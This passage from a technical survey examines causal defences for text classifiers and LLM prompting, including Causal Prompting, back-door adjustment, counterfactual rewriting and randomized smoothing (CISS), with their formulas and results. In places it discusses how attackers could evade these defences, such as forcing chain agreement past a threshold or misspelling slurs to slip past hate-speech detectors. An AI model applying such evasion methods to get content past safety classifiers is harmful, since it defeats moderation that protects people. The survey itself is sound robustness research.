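Causal Prompting did better on the altered texts in every comparison. The sentiment results look most like a gain in robustness, because accuracy on the original texts barely changed. LLaMA2's 16-point gain on the altered inference texts looks less like one, because it also gained 18 points on the original texts.

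These figures should not be read as robust accuracy, because many of the altered texts are not adversarial perturbations in the sense used here. Of the 1,239 altered sentiment texts, 466 reverse the opinion about the feature, so the correct label changes. In the inference task, some changes replace numbers or swap words for their opposites, which can also change the correct label. The altered fact-checking pairs keep the original label but state a different, contrary fact instead of rewording the original one. These are good tests of whether a model's predictions depend on the details of a text. None of them involved a search, so the changes were the same for every model and method tested.

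Three of the changes to the sentiment and inference texts do leave the correct label unchanged. One reverses opinions about other features of the product, another adds opposite opinions about other features, and the third adds a meaningless sentence to the first sentence of an inference pair. *Causal Prompting* breaks down the results by type of change, though its totals do not match those in the table above. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 72.6% under self-consistency to 75.6% for the reversed opinions, from 71.3% to 72.1% for the added opinions, and from 78.4% to 80.6% for the added sentences. LLaMA2 gained more, rising from 59.3% to 65.2%, from 40.3% to 50.0% and from 29.9% to 46.8%, in the same order. Plain demonstrations without reasoning had already given LLaMA2 43.5% on the added sentences, so most of its gain there recovered accuracy lost by using chains of thought.

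It matters for security that the method applies the causal steps only when the original 40 chains disagree enough, meaning that the share of the most common answer is below a threshold. Applying the steps to every text significantly reduced LLaMA3's accuracy on the classification tasks. The developers explain that the wrong and corrected chains in the prompt usually have opposite labels, which can lead the model to abandon a right answer. The published results use the best threshold for each model and task, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

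For LLaMA3 on sentiment, that threshold was 0.6, so an attacker who gets 24 of the 40 chains to agree on a wrong label bypasses the causal part of the defence. Ordinary attacks on text classifiers are already designed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong label.

A text that goes through every step requires 120 pieces of generated reasoning. The method still outperformed self-consistency when both used the same amount of computation, so its gains are not due only to more sampling.

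### The argument about fixed queries

Two papers from 2025 argue that the standard front-door method does not suit language models, because the query is fixed and nobody can intervene on it.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, deal with opinions that a text implies without using emotional words, as in "The wait time was endless". The model reasons in three stages: it finds the feature under discussion, infers the opinion about it, and then picks a label. As a replacement for the standard formula, they propose

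P(y | do(x)) = Σₜ P(t | do(x)) P(y | do(t))

where t is a chain of thought. But this *is* the standard formula, at the point where its two halves have been joined and before anyone fills in the terms. They then fill them in as usual, with group sizes for the first factor and an average over prompts for the second. They even justify the first factor by pointing out that the user has full control of the prompt and can therefore set it at will, which is hard to square with the claim that intervention is impossible.

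Even so, their results are good. They tested the method on original and altered versions of restaurant and laptop reviews, with LLaMA-3 as the language model. The table shows F1 scores. THOR is an earlier method that also reasons in three stages but chooses its answer by voting.

| Method | Restaurants, original | Restaurants, altered | Laptops, original | Laptops, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
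| Self-consistency | 90.7 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| THOR | 88.1 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | 94.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 83.6 |

Their method lost about four points on the altered texts, while self-consistency lost nine to eleven. THOR, which makes no causal adjustment, lost only four to six, so the structured reasoning may account for much of the stability. Ren and colleagues describe the alterations only as subtle changes that preserve meaning and add misleading structures, so it is hard to tell how strong the test was.

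Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, make a more substantial change. They work on question answering, where the prompt includes documents E that may affect both the query and the reasoning. They therefore use the conditional front-door formula, with documents in the place that film genre had in the earlier example. Because the query q is fixed, they then drop the formula's inner sum over other queries q' and use q itself. Writing c for the chain of thought and a for the answer, this leaves

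Σₑ P(e) Σ_c P(c | q, e) P(a | c, q, e)

This step undoes the method. The sum over c now just adds up the ways of arriving at answer a, so it equals P(a | q, e), and the whole expression becomes

Σₑ P(a | q, e) P(e)

That is back-door adjustment for the documents, and it no longer includes the chain of thought or any correction for the model's hidden bias. The step was also unnecessary. An expression for do(q) always concerns one fixed q, and the sum over q' only describes the other queries in the data, so computing it doesn't require changing the query.

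Zhao and colleagues' system also departs slightly from the shortened formula. A language model picks the five names or terms in the documents that matter most to the question and invents a substitute for each. The system makes five false versions of the documents, each with four of the five substitutes, and has the model reason from them. It gives a high score to chains whose answer changes when the facts change but whose reasoning stays similar. It therefore uses the probability that the answer changes in place of P(a | c, q, e).

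This method checks whether a model is reading its documents. In one example, the question asks for the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray*. Three of five reasoning chains gave "Jaret", another cast member's middle name, and two gave "Marie", the correct answer. A majority vote would pick "Jaret", but the new method picked "Marie". On four sets of questions, the method gave exactly the right answer 40.6% of the time with LLaMA-3, compared with 37.9% for Causal Prompting and 36.3% for self-consistency.

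Zhao and colleagues tested robustness on science questions by adding irrelevant material to the supporting documents or shuffling half of the sentences in them. Their method's share of exact answers fell from 63.1% to 62.3% with irrelevant material and to 62.2% with shuffling. Causal Prompting fell from 61.6% to 58.7% and 59.8%, respectively. Random noise in supporting documents is much milder than an attack, and none of the four tasks was text classification.

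### Whether a model's own reasoning can be unconfounded

Front-door adjustment requires that no hidden cause affect both the mediator and the answer. If the confounder is bias from pre-training, this condition is very hard to believe for a chain of thought, since the same biased model writes both. *Causal Prompting* acknowledges that the bias may affect the chain, but leaves this arrow out of the graph for simplicity. It justifies the omission by arguing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step.

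Sometimes the bias is visible in the chain. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, use the same kind of method against social stereotypes. In one of their questions, security staff are talking to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the model has to say who stole merchandise. In one group of chains, the model notes that there is no evidence against either. In another, it cites racist stereotypes about crime and concludes that the Black receptionist must be responsible. The hidden bias has clearly affected the mediator, but the paper's causal graph has no arrow from the bias to the mediator. In the earlier invented example, omitting such an arrow more than doubled the estimated effect.

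Causal Prompting argues that grouping many chains stops any single biased one from dominating. This helps if the bias appears in a few chains out of 40, but not if it shifts all of them, as one would expect from a bias built into the model's weights.

It is also doubtful that written reasoning fully mediates the effect of the input on the answer. *Causal Prompting* cites research finding that a model's answer does not necessarily follow from its written reasoning. Yang and colleagues note that researchers can only put a given chain of reasoning in the prompt and cannot force the model to follow it.

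More fundamentally, pre-training bias may not be a confounder here. The model has the same weights for every text, so its bias is constant and cannot make the prompt and the answer correlate. As with any trained classifier, one can measure P(a | do(x)) for the model's answers directly by sending the prompt many times and counting the answers. If a front-door prompting method produces different figures, they instead describe how the model answers after it has seen corrections of similar mistakes.

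Defining the outcome instead as the *correct* label, as a human reader would give it, has the same problem as machine-made paraphrases, because the reader never saw the model's reasoning.

The corrections plainly help, and asking a model to reconsider a stereotyped argument is sensible, but for these reasons the front-door theorem gives no assurance about what happens under attack. The model writes its reasoning after reading the altered text, so a change that causes the model to err can also introduce errors into the chain. The total variation bound from earlier would limit the damage if the text affected the answer only through the chain, but these methods put the altered text back into the second prompt, where it can also affect the answer directly. Leaving the text out of that prompt would make the bound apply, but the answer would then depend entirely on the chain. If the chain omitted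 the insult in an abusive post, the model could not correct the omission by rereading the post.

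## Adjusting for measured confounders and training on counterfactual text

The front-door methods all had trouble with the mediator, but a classifier doesn't need one if the training data record the confounder. It can instead use back-door adjustment, which averages the prediction over the confounder's overall distribution. Other causal methods rewrite the training texts or add a penalty to the training loss.

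Most experiments on these methods measure robustness to distribution shift, in which the mix of texts changes between training and use but nobody picks the changes to cause errors. Accuracy under a shift is an average over many texts, while an attacker needs only one change that makes the classifier mislabel a given text. A classifier can therefore do well under a shift and still be easy to attack.

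### When the training data record the confounder

In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. If 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data are men, an ordinary classifier learns to treat words that men use more often as evidence of living in New York.

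Their classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every word a user has written and converts the total into a probability. In training, it also gets two extra features that record the user's gender. The gender of a new user is unknown, so the program calculates the probability once for each gender and averages the results:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) σ(w·x + b_z)

Here w·x is the total of the word weights, b_z the weight for gender z, and σ the function that turns a total into a probability. Both terms of the sum rise with w·x, so averaging never changes which of two users looks more like a New Yorker. It can only move the threshold between the labels. The protection must therefore come almost entirely from training, where the gender features explain part of the label and the gendered words no longer have to. (In the earlier table of professionals and amateurs, jargon would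 likewise get a weight of zero once the model knew the type of reviewer.)

Scaling the gender features changes the strength of the adjustment. Logistic regression normally discourages large weights by penalising the square of each one. If the gender features take the value 10 instead of 1, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. The model then attributes more to gender and less to gendered words.

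Landeiro and Culotta varied the link between gender and city separately in the training and test data, from 10% to 90%, while keeping the overall shares of each gender and city fixed. The stronger adjustment did about 20 percentage points better than ordinary logistic regression when the link differed greatly between the training and test data, and at most about 2 points worse when the link was the same in both. Words associated with a city kept most of their weight, while the weights of gendered words fell close to zero.

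The benefit was smaller for film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror, partly because only about 18% of the films were. A third test used speeches from the Canadian Parliament to predict a speaker's party. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so a classifier trained on the earlier speeches can confuse the language of government with the language of Liberals. With only five examples from the later parliament, discarding most of the data to keep a balanced sample worked best. The adjustment overtook this approach at 58 examples. This makes sense because the earlier data contain no Liberals in opposition, so positivity fails and the adjustment cannot separate party from being in government without the later examples.

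Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, extended the tests to six datasets, with gradual as well as abrupt shifts and several confounders at once. They also discussed the effects of errors in the recorded confounder.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Adding gendered words to a tweet would probably have little effect on the adjusted classifier, but an attacker who replaced or misspelled local place names would still be changing words with large weights.

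### Hateful words as the measured variable

Data on a confounder such as gender has to come from outside the text. Tiwari, Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection via Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, instead adjust for part of the text. They divide each post into target words H, mostly slurs and other emotionally charged words, and the remaining text X. The writer's hidden intent I affects both, and both affect the label Y. This creates the back-door path X ← I → H → Y, and adjusting for H blocks it. Tiwari and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers rely too much on the target words, so an attacker who misspells or replaces them can get a hateful post past the classifier.

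To measure this reliance, they use causal strength, which compares predictions before and after one removes the arrow from H to Y. Without the arrow, the prediction averages over all target words h′, whichever one the post contains:

P_cut(y | x) = Σ_h′ P(y | x, h′) P(h′)

Causal strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original predictions P(y | x, h) and these averaged ones. Adding it to the usual training loss with a weight λ gives

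L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_I

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. L_I is the same loss calculated from the averaged prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a hateful post a 0.99 probability of being hateful, but the average falls to 0.40 when the program substitutes other target words. Then L_CE is 0.01 and L_I is 0.92. With λ = 0.5, the total is about 0.46, so training pushes the classifier to recognise the hatred in the rest of the post.

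The averaged prediction is also the back-door formula for P(y | do(x)), adjusting for H. Setting λ = 1 therefore trains the classifier on the back-door adjustment alone, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The method generalises back-door adjustment because a developer can also set λ to any value in between.

Tiwari and colleagues combined three collections of posts and kept the 27,368 that contained a word from a list of 572. They trained their model, CEBERT, with 16 words drawn at random from this list. The word-level attack replaced every listed word in the test posts with a random word from the list, and the character-level attack misspelled every listed word. The table gives accuracy, with macro F1 in brackets. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hateful and ordinary posts, so a classifier cannot score well by ignoring the rarer kind. The last row is calculated from the 82% share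 of hateful posts in the data.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Words replaced | Words misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.9% (84.0) | 69.6% (59.6) | 73.2% (65.4) |
| TAVAT, an adversarial training method | 91.6% (86.4) | 67.6% (59.4) | 72.7% (66.0) |
| RanMask, a certified defence | 90.8% (84.0) | 69.8% (59.2) | 72.3% (64.2) |
| CEBERT | 87.6% (77.4) | 85.9% (75.0) | 86.0% (75.2) |
| Answering "hateful" every time | 82.4% (45.2) | 82.4% (45.2) | 82.4% (45.2) |

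Neither attack affects CEBERT much, and its macro F1 is much higher than it would be if it always answered "hateful". But the attacks are weak in that they made random changes and didn't search for the replacement that would do most damage. The word-level attack is also too strong in one respect, because 446 of the 572 listed words are hateful and it will often have put a slur into an ordinary post. A human reader might then call the post hateful, but the test still counts "ordinary" as correct.

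The defence also had an advantage because its training words came from the attacker's own list. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse if the list omits words that attackers change. An attacker could also leave the slurs alone and reword the rest of the post, which CEBERT now relies on more.

### Texts rewritten to change the label

Another way to break spurious correlations is to add training texts in which they don't hold. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and vice versa, with no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. "Sports" now appears once under each label, so it no longer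 helps predict either. The workers didn't have to know which correlations were spurious, because anything they left unchanged appeared equally under both labels.

With 3,400 training reviews in each case, replacing half of the original reviews with rewritten ones had these effects on accuracy:

| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
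| Linear classifier, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Linear classifier, originals and rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, originals and rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The improvement on Amazon reviews matters most because the rewritten test reviews come from the same kind of worker as the rewritten training reviews and may reflect the same writing habits. BERT could distinguish originals from rewrites 77% of the time.

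A counterfactual rewrite is close to the opposite of an adversarial perturbation, because it changes the correct label and the classifier's prediction must change to match. Training on rewrites might help against an attacker who inserts "horror" into a positive review, but it does not expose the classifier to misspellings or unusual synonyms. Kaushik and colleagues did not test an attack.

Human rewriting is slow. Workers took about five minutes per review, and the study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) automates the work with a large language model, which breaks a text into statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "(Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh)". The method then identifies which words are important to each of several classifiers. The language model changes the label by rewriting statements that contain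 words important to most of the classifiers. It keeps statements containing words important to only a minority, because these words are assumed to be spurious. Finally, it shuffles or drops some of the other statements and writes a new text from the result.

The voting rule is questionable. If horror films get worse reviews throughout the training data, every classifier can learn that correlation, and the vote will then count "horror" as a genuine reason for the label.

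CoBA raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews from 91.5% to 95.4%, and its reported accuracy on reviews rewritten by humans rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. But Kaushik and colleagues had already measured 88.3% accuracy on their rewritten reviews with a BERT model trained only on 19,000 original reviews, so much of the second gain may be due to an unusually weak baseline. The tests covered ordinary accuracy, gender bias and new sources of text, but did not include an attacker who searched for errors.

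### Requiring the same output when an irrelevant feature changes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the goal directly. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

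If Z stood for every change an attacker could make without altering the correct label, this would be complete robustness. In practice, Z has to be something recorded in the training data.

The training data don't contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked on ordinary data. The conditions depend on the direction of causation. If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion does, the classifier's outputs must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the outputs must be independent of Z overall. Training enforces the relevant condition by penalising differences in output between groups with different values of Z.

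Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. In one test on Amazon reviews, the label, which affects the text, was whether the product belonged to the "Clothing" category, and Z was the reviewer's sentiment. The penalty meant for the opposite causal direction made the classifier *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives. In a simpler test, Z determined whether "the" became a string such as "thexxxxx". With the right penalty, the share of predicted labels that changed when Z did fell to 1.4%. The best result with the wrong penalty was 2.8%.

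These conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because they compare groups. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of favourable horror reviews and 80% of favourable comedy reviews as positive. It meets the condition, but an attacker might still flip the label of a particular review by changing the genre it mentions, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the group percentages.

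Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee for distribution shifts that change only the spurious link between Z and the label, leaving the causal graph and the shares of the labels the same. Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest average training loss is also the best invariant classifier after any such shift. Someone who edits texts after seeing how the classifier responds is not limited to such shifts, and the guarantee covers only average loss.

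### Necessary and sufficient words

All these methods need someone to decide what is spurious. One proposal is to estimate each word's causal effect on the label and discard words with small effects. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, point out that the effect of "excellent" is small in "This movie is excellent and marvelous", because the sentence is positive without it. In reviews of Kindle books, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones.

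They therefore use two other quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label without the word. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if one added the word. Both concern what would have happened to the same text, which nobody observes. They can still be calculated if a word never pushes the label in different directions in different texts. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, given the same surrounding text. For a positive word,

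PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.90 to 0.98 in a sentence that is already favourable. The effect is 0.08 and the probability of necessity (PN) is about 0.08, but the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.80. If "and" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.50 to 0.52, the effect is 0.02, and PN and PS are both about 0.04. PS therefore separates the two words much better than the effect does.

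Cheng and colleagues blank out the words with the lowest PN and PS and retrain the classifier. This improved accuracy on sentences where a spurious word points to the wrong label, which tests robustness to distribution shift rather than to attack. The choice of words was less convincing. On IMDB reviews, the better version used additional features and human labels for some words, but only 46% of the words it removed had been marked as spurious by people, compared with 32% for the comparable method based on average effects. On Kindle reviews, 41% of the removed words were spurious, which is slightly below the 44% or so expected from choosing at random, since 119 of the 270 candidate words were spurious.

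The assumption about direction also fails for words like "not", as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use such words to make a broader objection. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), and a classifier should ignore it as irrelevant. "Not" also correlates with certain labels and has a low PS, because adding it does not reliably produce any one label. But its PN is high, so a reader who ignored it would often get the label wrong.

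Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing irrelevant and necessary features from a model's internal representation. The model's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was an added "!!", which they had linked to one of the labels, and the necessary feature was the share of words that the two sentences have in common. Removing "!!" reduced accuracy only a little, whereas removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the group of examples they measured, in which overlap is high but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

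Balancing the training data did not make models invariant to the necessary feature either. Models trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had no correlation with the label in training. Low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. For example, inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowledge of Canada's climate.

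This helps to explain why CEBERT loses about three percentage points on unaltered posts. A slur is often what makes a post hateful, so the arrow from H to Y represents a real effect on readers, and weakening that arrow discards evidence. For word swaps and misspellings, a defence would ideally recognise the disguised slur instead of learning to classify the post without it.

### Measuring what a word does

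Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, estimate how strongly a classifier *should* react to a word, as opposed to how strongly it does. IMDB reviews containing "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but many of them only mention characters who fall in love. After adjusting for the rest of the review, Frees and Pollack estimate that the word itself raises the probability of a positive review by 2.9 points. A penalty in training can then keep the classifier's reaction to "love" close to that figure.

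It is unclear how far the 2.9 can be trusted. In validation tests, Frees and Pollack inserted "artichoke" into reviews and changed some labels to create a known effect. With a simple output layer and the training schedule they later used for "love", their estimates were off by an average of 20% to 28% of the true effect. With a more complex output layer, they estimated a true effect of −0.25 as +0.246. They also acknowledge that the data violate positivity, because the surrounding text almost determines whether a given word appears. They aimed to make classifiers easier to interpret and did not test a shift or an attack.

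It is easier to find out how a trained classifier does react, since one can edit the text and run the classifier again. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes features that might be shortcuts, each with a short program that checks whether a text has the feature. The method keeps the features that statistical tests show to be correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove the feature without changing the meaning. The program confirms that the feature is gone, and a third language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by enough on average, the classifier was using the shortcut.

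Ten shortcuts passed the statistical tests on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although this pattern raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data. A classifier therefore does not necessarily depend on a correlation in the data, which is a problem for any defence that starts from the training data alone.

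The confirmed shortcuts can also guide retraining. On online comments, the most accurate method raised BERT's accuracy for the worst-served combination of label and demographic group from 59.0% to 71.8%, without human labels for the groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, a different method raised accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%. The HANS sentences are fixed in advance rather than adapted to the classifier.

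In sentiment classification, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word features on two sets of film reviews and found that BERT exploited none of them. Removing the features while preserving the meaning changed the average probability by less than one percentage point. On one of the two sets, SST-2, TextFooler fooled an undefended BERT on almost every sentence. The models were trained separately, but both results could hold for a single model, because most rewordings of a sentence can be harmless even when a search finds one that flips the label.

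### Instruments from computer vision

Instrumental variables are another way to deal with an unmeasured confounder. An instrument is a variable that changes X, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects Y only through X, such as a lottery that decides who is offered a treatment. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) uses masks that sample an image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, as the human eye does, and varies the position of that point. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) train one network to estimate the causal features of adversarial images while another produces worst-case counterfactuals to disrupt it. They then add the estimated features to networks that already have a defence. Text has no obvious equivalent. Neighbouring pixels often make up for a missing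 one, but masking the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Like a machine-made paraphrase, a random mask applied after annotation also cannot have affected the labels. A website could instead ask a random half of its reviewers to comment on the acting, but that might change their opinion of the film as well as their wording, so it is not a valid instrument for their star ratings. It could work if the label were the judgement of a later reader who sees only the review, but it would reveal the effect of only one kind of change, and an attacker can choose among thousands.

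## Averaging over noise as a causal adjustment

Back-door adjustment needs a record of the confounder, but training data seldom record something as vague as writing style. Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS), which Zhao and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, uses random noise in place of the missing record. It defends against word substitutions at test time, not against trigger attacks. Unlike the causal defences described so far, it can prove for many texts that no permitted substitution changes the label.

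### How averaging over noise gives a guarantee

The proof relies on randomized smoothing, which predicts by the average or majority output over many randomly altered copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the guarantee for images. They start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

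Here ε is Gaussian noise: every number in the input gets its own random addition from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "positive". The copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who changes x shifts the whole cloud. How fast the 90% falls depends on where f draws the boundary between its labels. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. To have 90% of the cloud on its positive side, such a boundary must lie 1.28σ from the centre, so the attacker has to move the centre at least that far before "positive" loses its majority. With two labels, the guaranteed radius is

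R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of copies with the winning label and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The theorem assumes nothing about f, and no larger radius can follow from p alone.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides information the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, with four times as much noise, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

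### Noise in the role of the confounder

The causal graph for CISS has four variables. The text X affects its content C, which affects the label Y. The confounder N, which stands for style and anything else an attacker can manipulate without changing the content, affects both X and Y. Back-door adjustment for N gives

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

This is the formula from the table of professionals and amateurs, with an integral because style can vary continuously.

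Zhao and colleagues noticed that a smoothed classifier computes an expression of the same form. If we treat f(x + n) as p(y | x, n) and the Gaussian distribution as p(n), then averaging f over the noise is the adjustment. On this reading, randomized smoothing works because it estimates a causal effect.

### An encoder that limits the attacker

CISS can't add numerical noise directly to words, so it first uses a small neural network, the encoder s, to turn the text x into numbers. It then adds noise to s(x). A second small network converts the noisy result into a form that BERT accepts, and BERT predicts the label.

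The radius R now limits how far the *encoded* text may move. To link it to actual words, CISS needs a number R̂ such that no permitted substitution moves s(x) by more than R̂. It gets one from interval bounds, using the method of Jia and colleagues. For each word, the program finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the word's representation takes across all permitted replacements. It then carries these ranges through the encoder layer by layer. If sᵢ is the i-th output for the original text, and lᵢ and uᵢ are its lower and upper bounds, then

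R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² )

For example, an encoder might have only two outputs. The first is 0.2 for the original text and stays between −0.1 and 0.8 for every permitted version, so it moves by at most 0.6. The second is 1.0 for the original and stays between 0.2 and 1.5, so it moves by at most 0.8. Then R̂ = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. One pass through the encoder covers every combination of substitutions, even when there are too many to try.

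The method overestimates the movement because it treats each quantity separately. Suppose two quantities inside a network are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. When Zhao and colleagues tried interval bounds on all of BERT, they were too loose to use. CISS therefore applies the bounds only to its shallow encoder and relies on noise for everything after it.

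Training minimises two losses. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, calculated with noise added:

L_cls = average of −log f_y(s(x) + n)

The second penalises texts for which the guaranteed radius does not exceed the attacker's reach by a margin m:

L_robust = average of max(0, R̂ − R + m)

The total loss is L_cls + γL_robust, with γ = 4, m = 1 and σ = 1 in the main experiments. Reducing L_robust can make the encoder less sensitive to substitutions, which lowers R̂, or make BERT more consistent under noise, which raises R. Zhao and colleagues prove that when γ is at least 1/m, the total loss is at least the share of texts that would lack a certificate, so minimising the loss pushes that share down too.

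### One certificate worked through

For a review with R̂ = 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the radius is 1.28 if 90% of the noisy copies get the label "positive". This is more than R̂, so CISS certifies the label. If the share is only 80%, the radius is 0.84 and CISS does not certify the label. In the worst case, a shift of 1.0 could reduce 90% to 61%, still a majority, but it could reduce 80% to 44%. A review with this R̂ needs a share of at least 84% for certification.

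A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists, because the interval bounds may overstate the shift and the true boundary is probably less damaging than the worst one.

The program cannot calculate the share exactly, so it estimates it by sampling. It draws 50 noisy copies to pick the likeliest label, then 30,000 more to find a lower limit for that label's share with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 30,000 copies get that label, the lower limit is 0.99977, which caps the radius at 3.5. Zhao and colleagues report that certifying the 25,000 IMDB test reviews takes about 12 hours on one graphics processor. That would mean processing about 17,000 noisy copies a second, which seems very fast for BERT, so they may have certified only a sample. A faster setting with 300 copies and 95% confidence gave almost the same certified accuracy, 90.47% instead of 90.58% on Yelp restaurant reviews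 and 75.25% instead of 76.45% on IMDB.

### Results against word swaps and unseen attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared CISS with a smaller network trained with interval bounds throughout, and with SAFER, which smooths by swapping random synonyms into the text itself. All three had to withstand the same list of substitutions, with no limit on how many words changed. The "certified" column below gives certified accuracy in per cent, and the other columns give robust accuracy under three attacks.

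| Data and method | Certified | ASCC | Syntactic | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, interval bounds | 83.81 | 84.45 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Yelp, SAFER | 80.63 | 80.63 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Yelp, CISS | 90.58 | 91.72 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| IMDB, interval bounds | 68.60 | 74.80 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| IMDB, SAFER | 69.20 | 69.20 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
| IMDB, CISS | 76.45 | 78.29 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

The ASCC attack searches blends of the permitted words for the most damaging one, then converts it back into real words. It reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 50.09% on Yelp and 5.68% on IMDB. For CISS, the certified lower bound on robust accuracy against these substitutions is less than two points below the upper bound given by ASCC, so the true value is known to within two points.

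SAFER's certified accuracy and its accuracy under ASCC are identical to two decimal places on both data sets. That could happen only if the attack succeeded on every text that SAFER failed to certify, or if someone entered the certified figure twice. Under ASCC, comparing CISS with interval bounds is therefore more reliable than comparing it with SAFER. CISS leads interval bounds by 7.3 points on Yelp and 3.5 on IMDB.

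The last two columns give results for changes that CISS was not trained on. The syntactic attack applies HiddenKiller's paraphrases at test time, without poisoning the training data, and adds word substitutions and irrelevant sentences. The editing attack repeats, deletes and replaces words, up to an edit distance of 10 on Yelp and 50 on IMDB. Zhao and colleagues label these results "certified accuracy", but they can only be robust accuracy because the interval bounds cover only listed substitutions.

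CISS scores highest in every column. Zhao and colleagues credit this to smoothing in the semantic space, which they think also removes confounders that unseen attacks exploit. If so, CISS should lose less than the other methods when the attack changes from ASCC to an unseen one. On Yelp, CISS loses 11.0 and 8.6 points, while interval bounds, which use no noise, lose 10.8 and 9.2. On IMDB, CISS loses about 4 points and interval bounds lose 7 to 8, but SAFER, which smooths the words, loses only 3 (if its ASCC figure is right). Most of CISS's lead under unseen attacks therefore seems to be the lead it already had on word swaps.

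### What the noise adjusts for

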